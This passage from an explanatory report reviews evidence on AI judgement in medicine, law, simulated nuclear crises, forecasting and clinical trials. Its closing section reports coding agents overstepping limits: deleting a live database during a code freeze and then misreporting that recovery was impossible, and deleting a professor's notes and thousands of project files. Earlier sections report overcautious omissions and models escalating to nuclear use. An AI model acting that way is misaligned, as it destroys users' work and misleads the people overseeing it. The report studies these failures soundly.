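Gringras scored omissions from 0 to 4 and compared the two versions of each case. The answers to patients were worse by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus marked them and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. The clearest evidence comes from actions that safety training might discourage, such as giving a dose schedule, on which models did 13.1 percentage points worse for patients. On other actions, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

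The benchmark can't reliably rank individual models. Claude Opus had the largest gap between doctors and patients, 0.65, when it marked its own answers, but the gap was only 0.06 when Gemini marked them. The two markers also differed in what they counted as an omission. Gemini found none in 86.6% of the answers in which Claude Opus found a harmful one. Two physicians using the same rubric as Gemini agreed with it about as closely as with each other, so the definition of an omission affects the result at least as much as the marker does.

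Gringras expected a larger gap in models with more safety training but found no such pattern among the five models that could be compared. The study did not compare older and newer versions. It is also a fault-finding test, since Gringras kept scenarios that had made at least four models overly cautious in pilot runs.

### Revising a judgement as information arrives

Doctors rarely receive all the facts at once, so medical schools use script concordance questions to test how well students revise a judgement. A question might describe the confused woman on warfarin, suggest a urinary infection, and then add that she fell four days ago. The student says how much the fall raises or lowers the likelihood of an infection, if at all. The score depends on how a panel of experts answered.

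In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior trainees or experienced doctors. Models trained to reason at length chose extreme answers too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should not change their judgement.

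Newer and more capable models were not consistently better. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.2%, below the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 54.4% in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it isn't an improvement. In ICT&health's *Study*, McCoy says that some methods of making models more helpful have increased their overconfidence. The results suggest that reasoning training did not automatically improve this skill. They are weaker evidence that today's models lack it, because several generations of models have appeared since these tests.

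*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested the same skill on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Models repeatedly estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, with or without seeing their previous estimate. In the main model tested, seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. In all eight models, it reduced accuracy more often than it improved it. Changing the previous estimate from 10% to 90% while keeping the medical facts the same raised the new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points.

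Relying on an earlier estimate isn't always a mistake, because it may reflect information that is no longer shown. A doctor would also take a colleague's note of a 90% risk seriously. The stronger evidence of error is that the models' own earlier estimates misled them more often than they helped. But even without an earlier estimate, the main model could barely predict which patients would need a ventilator. Its discrimination score was 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. All eight models were small or medium-sized and open. Larger versions did better in two of the three families that the researchers compared and worse in the third.

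### Whether newer models judge medical cases better

Other comparisons more strongly support the view that judgement improves with capability. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that newer models generally outperformed older ones on a test of clinical reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest score, 64%, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest, 78%. Most models also became more accurate when they received laboratory results and scans, as a doctor would.

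*Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* repeated a 2023 test using the same bone and joint cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the consensus of clinicians in 69.1% of cases, though this agreement doesn't guarantee that its answers were right. Where clinicians mostly agreed with each other, it matched or exceeded ChatGPT-4's earlier result. None of the newer models declined to answer any question, even though the test included controversial cases with several defensible answers.

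The strongest result in the models' favour comes from real emergency patients. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with two experienced doctors on cases from an American hospital. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model scored 67% and the doctors between 50% and 55%. Joseph Alderman of the University of Birmingham told the Science Media Centre that the study's cases were demanding and varied. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd points out that the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant once full test results were available. He or she also objects that five of the study's six experiments compared the model with doctors who had worked on different cases.

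Models do less well on some parts of a medical decision than on diagnosis. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 medical questions about privacy, fairness, misleading requests and similar problems. All 16 models tested did worse on these questions than on ordinary medical knowledge. One part changed only a patient's race and checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same. The average score on that part was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5. Five medical professionals did better on average than the four models compared with them.

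### Following precedent and being moved by sympathy

Legal cases test a different kind of judgement, because applying a rule correctly and reaching a fair result can conflict. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o versions of a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The versions differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o's decisions, like those of law students tested earlier, followed precedent and were little affected by sympathy for the defendant, whereas the judges' decisions were influenced by sympathy and little affected by precedent.

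Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a dispute over a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so 52% of the time. A newer model can apply a rule more reliably than judges, at least in a case with a clear legal answer.

Whether GPT-5 judges better depends on what judges should do. Someone who thinks they should apply the law as written will prefer GPT-5. Aristotle thought that general laws will always fit some cases badly and that a fair judge corrects them. On his view, a model that never departs from the rule falls short as a judge, although departing from it out of sympathy may be a different kind of mistake. Neither experiment had an agreed measure of when a departure was wise, so they can't show whether newer models are better at recognising exceptions.

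### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models on decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

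Claude used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. It had already chosen very aggressive actions on both occasions.

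GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches against the other models. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it too cautious.

Models could also describe a danger without acting on it. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a full nuclear strike on the same turn. Similarly, Gemini gave a correct warning in its plan for the cancer patient but still advised going ahead.

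Games like these can reveal that a model's restraint depends on the framing of the situation, but not how often it would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. The instructions cast the models as leaders of rival superpowers, and some scenarios specified that backing down would lead allies to defect. A model may also treat the exercise as a game to win, which would be reasonable. The study had no human players for comparison. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the scenarios' other differences.

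Payne did not compare older and newer versions of the models, but the models' styles resembled those that earlier models from the same companies showed in a much simpler game about cooperation. This is weak evidence that a company's models keep such tendencies as they become more capable.

### Research questions without a known answer

Research requires judgement about what to measure, which results to believe and when to stop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

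Engineering is easier to check than judgement, since a program that doesn't run produces an error message, but an unsuitable comparison or an overly strong conclusion doesn't. The failures are consistent with a gap between technical skill and judgement, but two questions are too few to measure the gap or show whether newer agents are closing it. The original authors may also have assessed the agents' work against their own approach.

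### Forecasting

The best evidence that judgement improves with capability comes from forecasting. A forecaster has to decide which facts bear on a question, such as whether a government will fall by August, and turn them into a probability. Nobody knows the answer when the forecast is due, so a model can't have memorised it. Researchers can later compare the forecast with what happened, so no marker has to decide what counts as good judgement.

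Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but had been 20 points a year earlier.

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The gap between two forecasters' scores is 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If the professionals had given an outcome 60%, a gap of 20 points would mean that the bots had given it about 49%, and a gap of 0.26 points would mean 59.8%.

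This scoring also penalises overconfidence severely. Compared with a forecast of 50%, a forecast of 99% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 391 if it doesn't. A bot therefore can't match professionals by guessing boldly, though bold guessing can help a model on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers. To draw level, the bots as a team had to get better at matching their confidence to the evidence.

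Some of the improvement may come from outside the models. A forecasting bot also includes software that searches for news and may combine several runs, and combining ten bots removes some of their random errors. But the professionals also benefited from being a team, and a change from 20 points to almost none in about a year is hard to explain without much better models.

Forecasting also has advantages that most high-stakes work lacks. Every question states exactly what the forecaster has to predict, and the outcome is known within months, so developers can find out which methods work and improve them. A clinic would not get such clear feedback on whether it was right to send the woman on warfarin for a scan. A good forecaster could tell the clinic that there was, say, a 10% chance she was bleeding inside the skull, but someone would still have to notice that her fall made this the question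 to ask, and decide how much a night in hospital would matter to her.

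## Randomised trials with people using the models

In most high-stakes uses, a model advises and a person makes the final decision. Good advice may not improve that decision if the person asks the wrong question or ignores the answer, and bad advice can make it worse. Researchers can measure the overall effect in a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. If the groups are large, a difference in their results is unlikely to come from differences between the people.

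### An early trial with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

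The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4 even though they consulted it, as every surviving chat transcript shows.

The 92% figure is uncertain because it comes from only three runs on each of six cases. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, while 29 of the 50 doctors used such models less than once a month or had never used one.

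*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they received the AI's opinion first or used it as a second opinion. Neither trial showed that a doctor with a model does better than the model alone.

### A newer model and 101 doctors

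Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial on the 100 consultations in their NOHARM benchmark. Each of 101 American doctors wrote plans for six patients, two without AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI products. This was a crossover trial, meaning that each doctor worked under every condition, so differences in skill between doctors affected the comparison less.

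The researchers scored the 606 plans the same way they scored the models' own. Doctors scored modestly higher when they were allowed to use AI, but still lower than the leading models working alone.

The chat transcripts help explain the gap. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. Doctors who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. Plans that combined the doctors' recommendations with all of GPT-5.4's would have outscored either set alone, so the doctors had thought of some useful actions that the model missed.

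A missing recommendation isn't always a mistake. A doctor may have rejected it for a good reason or considered it too obvious to write down, although the instructions asked for complete plans. The scoring may also favour models, because the researchers built the list of possible actions from the suggestions of eight language models. A doctor might have received no credit for a good idea that none of the eight had suggested.

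Some doctors who were allowed to use the AI ignored it. Those who used it scored much higher than those who didn't, but this comparison was not randomised. The doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in skill, or may have used it mainly on certain kinds of case.

### Members of the public with chatbots

Patients usually know less than doctors about which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

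| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming the condition or choosing where to seek care. Most of the gap between their accuracy and that of the models alone was in naming the condition, where the models were nearly perfect. The models alone were right about where to seek care only a little more than half the time, so even someone who followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

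People often left important symptoms out of their messages, whereas the models tested alone had received the whole description. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but often alongside wrong ones, and people did not reliably choose the right one for their final answer. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

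A more capable model might ask about the missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation. This trial tested three models from 2024, so the results can't show how much of the loss remains with the models of late 2026. They do show that a model's score on a complete written case can greatly overstate how much it will help a patient.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a model with real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes clinicians type during a visit. A green signal means the model found no problem, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians don't have to think of a question to ask, which avoids one problem in the trial with the public.

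*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda. The researchers call it a quality improvement study, but Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

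The benefit depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% and diagnostic errors by 6.4%, and both differences could have been due to chance. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. The results improved even though Penda was still using GPT-4o.

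Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, so most of those errors can't have stopped patients from feeling better within days. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

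Another limitation is that the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which may have made the care look better than it was. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A later trial that measured patients' outcomes

A second trial at Penda began in April 2025 with funding from the Gates Foundation (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

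Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. However, the number of patients from each clinic differed greatly between the groups. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimate slightly favoured AI Consult, and the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

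Experts did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group, as in the earlier study. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. In these clinics, clinicians ignored good advice far more often than the model gave bad advice. Unlike Penda in the earlier study, the researchers offered no incentives to use the tool.

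### What happens when the advice is wrong

A good model is seldom wrong, so an ordinary trial gives researchers few chances to see how people respond to its errors. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

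Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and those who received the originals scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

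Every doctor in the trial could use AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without any, though correct advice greatly improved their decisions.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors questions about skin diseases, then showed them a model's answers with sources and let them revise their own answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation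 seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

This was not a randomised trial, and some of the improvement could have come from the doctors thinking about each question twice. The doctors also judged the citations themselves, so those already convinced by an answer may have been more inclined to think the citations supported it. Still, a hospital can't assume that showing sources will protect doctors from errors.

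One real-world trial found no sign that doctors simply copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. But such a test detects general patterns, so it could miss a case in which a doctor accepted one bad suggestion.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

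A doctor who checks every answer from a model with a 10% error rate finds a mistake about once in ten checks. If the rate falls to 0.2%, the doctor finds one in about 500, and checking starts to seem like a waste of time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military systems in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. A busy doctor has good reason to give less attention to a source that is almost always right. More capable models may also make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be subtle.

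An experiment with mammograms shows how an AI's good record might make people less careful. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Every radiologist started with correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from that early success.

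Rarer errors can do less harm overall even if people miss a larger share of them. The share of a model's answers that are uncaught errors is its error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. Suppose an old model is wrong 10% of the time and doctors miss 40% of its errors, so 4% of its answers are uncaught errors. If a new model is wrong 5% of the time but doctors relax and miss 90% of its errors, the figure rises to 4.5%, and patients are slightly worse off. If the new model is wrong only 2% of the time, patients are better off even if doctors miss every error, provided that its errors are no more serious.

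The experiments can't supply the numbers for this calculation. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. The experiments show that people follow bad advice, but they don't measure how people's checking changes as errors become rare.

Warnings can help doctors direct their attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Doctors who saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The ratings averaged assessments from three other models. Such a system should work well on planted errors, but it could give a green rating to a mistake that all the models share. Models did share mistakes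 on some of the radiology questions in the tests by Wind and colleagues.

### Comparing the trials

The trials differ in almost every way that could affect their results.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 doctors | Usual reference sources | No clear gain in diagnostic reasoning |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 101 doctors | Usual sources without AI | Better written plans |
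| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 1,298 members of the public | Any usual source | No gain in naming conditions or choosing care |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | 106 clinicians with real patients | Usual care | Fewer errors in notes, no clear change in patients' recovery |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 103 clinicians with real patients | Usual care | No clear change in treatment failure |
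| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | GPT-4o | 44 doctors | The same advice without planted errors | Worse diagnostic reasoning |

The trials in the first two rows used different cases and scoring, and the doctors had changed too, so comparing them doesn't show whether a stronger model helped doctors more. In the later trial, 82 of the 101 doctors said they used AI at least sometimes. The improvement could come from the model, from the doctors' experience with AI, or from a scoring method that rewards complete plans.

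None of the trials in the table randomly assigned people to a weaker or stronger version of the same assistant while keeping everything else the same. This comparison is needed to find out whether greater capability improves people's decisions.

### Experiments that change the model

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. The translators' grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, a small but useful gain. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

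*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a later experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, had a different result. Access to any of 13 models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and people finished faster with newer models. The quality of the models' work alone improved with computing power, but the quality of people's work with them did not. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. But the average was well below 5, so many participants still had a reason to improve their work.

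The closest medical equivalent is an experiment by Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or experience and gave them questions from the American medical licensing exam. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer.

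| Model | Model's own accuracy | People changed from wrong to right | People changed from right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 23.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 18.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 18.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 12.0 points |
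| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 8.0 points |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 7.0 points |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 8.6 points |

People gained more than twice as much from the four most accurate models as from the three least accurate ones. This is good evidence that capability improves assisted decisions, at least on exam questions. The better models also tended to lead people from a right answer to a wrong one less often, but not consistently. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so more often than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. There were only about 117 answers per model on average, so each of these rates depends on only a few cases.

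When participants started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they still switched to it only 36.4% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also found that the way a model presents information can mislead people. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing was well, then switched to a wrong answer because the model had emphasised possible hearing loss.

The participants read finished analyses of questions that already contained the relevant facts, so the experiment leaves out the conversation, where Bean and colleagues found that much was lost. Penda's clinics could run a fuller test by giving half of the clinicians a newer model, because Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that another model can replace GPT-4o without any other change to the software. Measuring the effect on deaths or hospital admissions would be much harder. Agweyu and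 colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

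## Records from deployed systems and surveys

Trials cover only the tasks, models and people that researchers choose. Court rulings, news reports and company statements also cover uses that no researcher thought to test, such as asking an AI agent to renumber the pages of a law professor's notes. These records can reveal failures that trials miss, but they can't show how often models fail.

To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many failures there were and how many times people used the model. If reported failures rise from 100 to 500 a year while use rises from one million to ten million occasions, there are five times as many reports, but the rate of reported failures halves, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. For most uses of language models, nobody knows how many times people used the model. Failure counts are also incomplete, because people overlook some failures and choose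 not to report others.

### Invented citations in court filings

A chatbot can invent a court decision for a lawyer to cite, complete with a plausible name, date and page number. Damien Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting examples in April 2025 to find out whether this was a real problem. By November 2026 his database contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

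Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. One of its earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American injury claim from 2023 in which two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

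A later case had much worse consequences for the client. Failla's ruling in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a federal case in New York, describes a brief filed in June 2025 for a company accused of trademark infringement. Of the 60 cases the company's lawyer cited, 14 did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his written reply included a quotation that he attributed to the *Mata* decision but had come from an article about it. He then submitted another document that cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. In what appears to be the same dispute, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

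The lawyer said he had run the first brief through AI programs three times before filing it, but admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes the judge's explanation that she objected to his unreliable methods of checking, his refusal to verify his work and his lack of honesty about it, not to the use of AI as such. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed all 14 invented citations.

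Each entry in the database therefore usually involves both a model inventing something and a person failing to check it. The number of entries can rise because models invent more or because people check less, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64% of the entries in a British collection of suspected AI errors in legal cases as involving people who represented themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, and that the collection includes cases in which nobody has confirmed that AI was responsible. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, again cited a nonexistent case.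 The court called this "unsatisfactory" but decided it had not affected the outcome.

### Worse models or more use

Langham (2026) counts 11 American cases in Charlotin's database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for roughly the first seven months of 2026. To find out whether models had become worse, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced.

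Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their case citations, meaning that the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The newer model was more capable in general but less reliable at this task.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives them more opportunities for error. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Citing more obscure cases doesn't explain the newer models' higher rate on its own, because GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and still had the lowest rate.

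However, the change in models can't account for most of the growth in court cases. Recorded American cases increased about 14-fold between 2024 and 2025, but even GPT-5.1's rate was only about five times the lowest rate and well below GPT-3.5's. GPT-5.1 also arrived too late to affect most of the 2025 cases. More likely, the number of cases grew because many more people used chatbots to write legal documents, and because judges and Charlotin were looking harder for such cases.

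The count has since fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If that is right, greater capability has reduced a serious error in real use. If the use of chatbots in legal work has also continued to grow, the error rate has fallen faster than the count. Liu and colleagues did not test any models from 2026, so their results don't contradict this.

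Other explanations are possible. Courts take time to rule, and in the *Flycatcher* case nearly eight months passed between the first faulty brief and the judgment. Some cases from late 2026 may therefore involve older models, and errors by the newest models may not have reached the database yet. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues punished. Lee writes that he was wrong to expect better technology to have largely solved the problem by October 2026.

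The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in which an American appeals court observed that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. A judge can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. If models have replaced obvious inventions with subtle misstatements, the count could fall while courts are misled at least as often as before.

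Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do this checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 tools to search legal databases. The model found 84.4% of the errors overall and 83.2% of the false claims about what a case had decided. Its combined score for precision and recall was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs, so a larger share of the warnings would be false, and a busy lawyer might start to ignore them.

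In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues also attribute some of the missed errors to a lack of information. Free databases often omit official page numbers, so the model could not check whether a citation pointed to the right page. Better access to court records would solve this problem, which even a more capable model would face without that access.

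### Agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent's mistake can cause damage before anyone has a chance to check. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a "code freeze", an instruction not to change anything in the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

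The instruction was explicit and the agent could restate it afterwards, so the deletion was not due to a lack of knowledge. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because language models can describe a process they did not use. Anthropic's researchers found this when they asked Claude how it had added two numbers.

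The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling the system back to an earlier version, but he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's guide listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. The agent either lacked this fact or failed to use it, and it answered confidently when it could have consulted the guide. A user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data.

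More capable agents have also deleted files. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Claude also deleted a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

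Renumbering pages requires no specialist knowledge, and any competent assistant would know that it doesn't involve deleting a syllabus. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Baude had told Claude not to delete his files, but he shouldn't have needed to. People leave most limits on a task unstated because they expect others to infer them. An agent needs judgement to work out which actions a request permits, and Claude misjudged a case that would have been easy for a person.

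A third incident may have had a different cause. In September 2026 the programming agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross attributes this to the agent misidentifying where the test copy ended because of a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. If that is right, the agent made an error about the files rather than disregarding the instruction. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes the deletion only as alleged.

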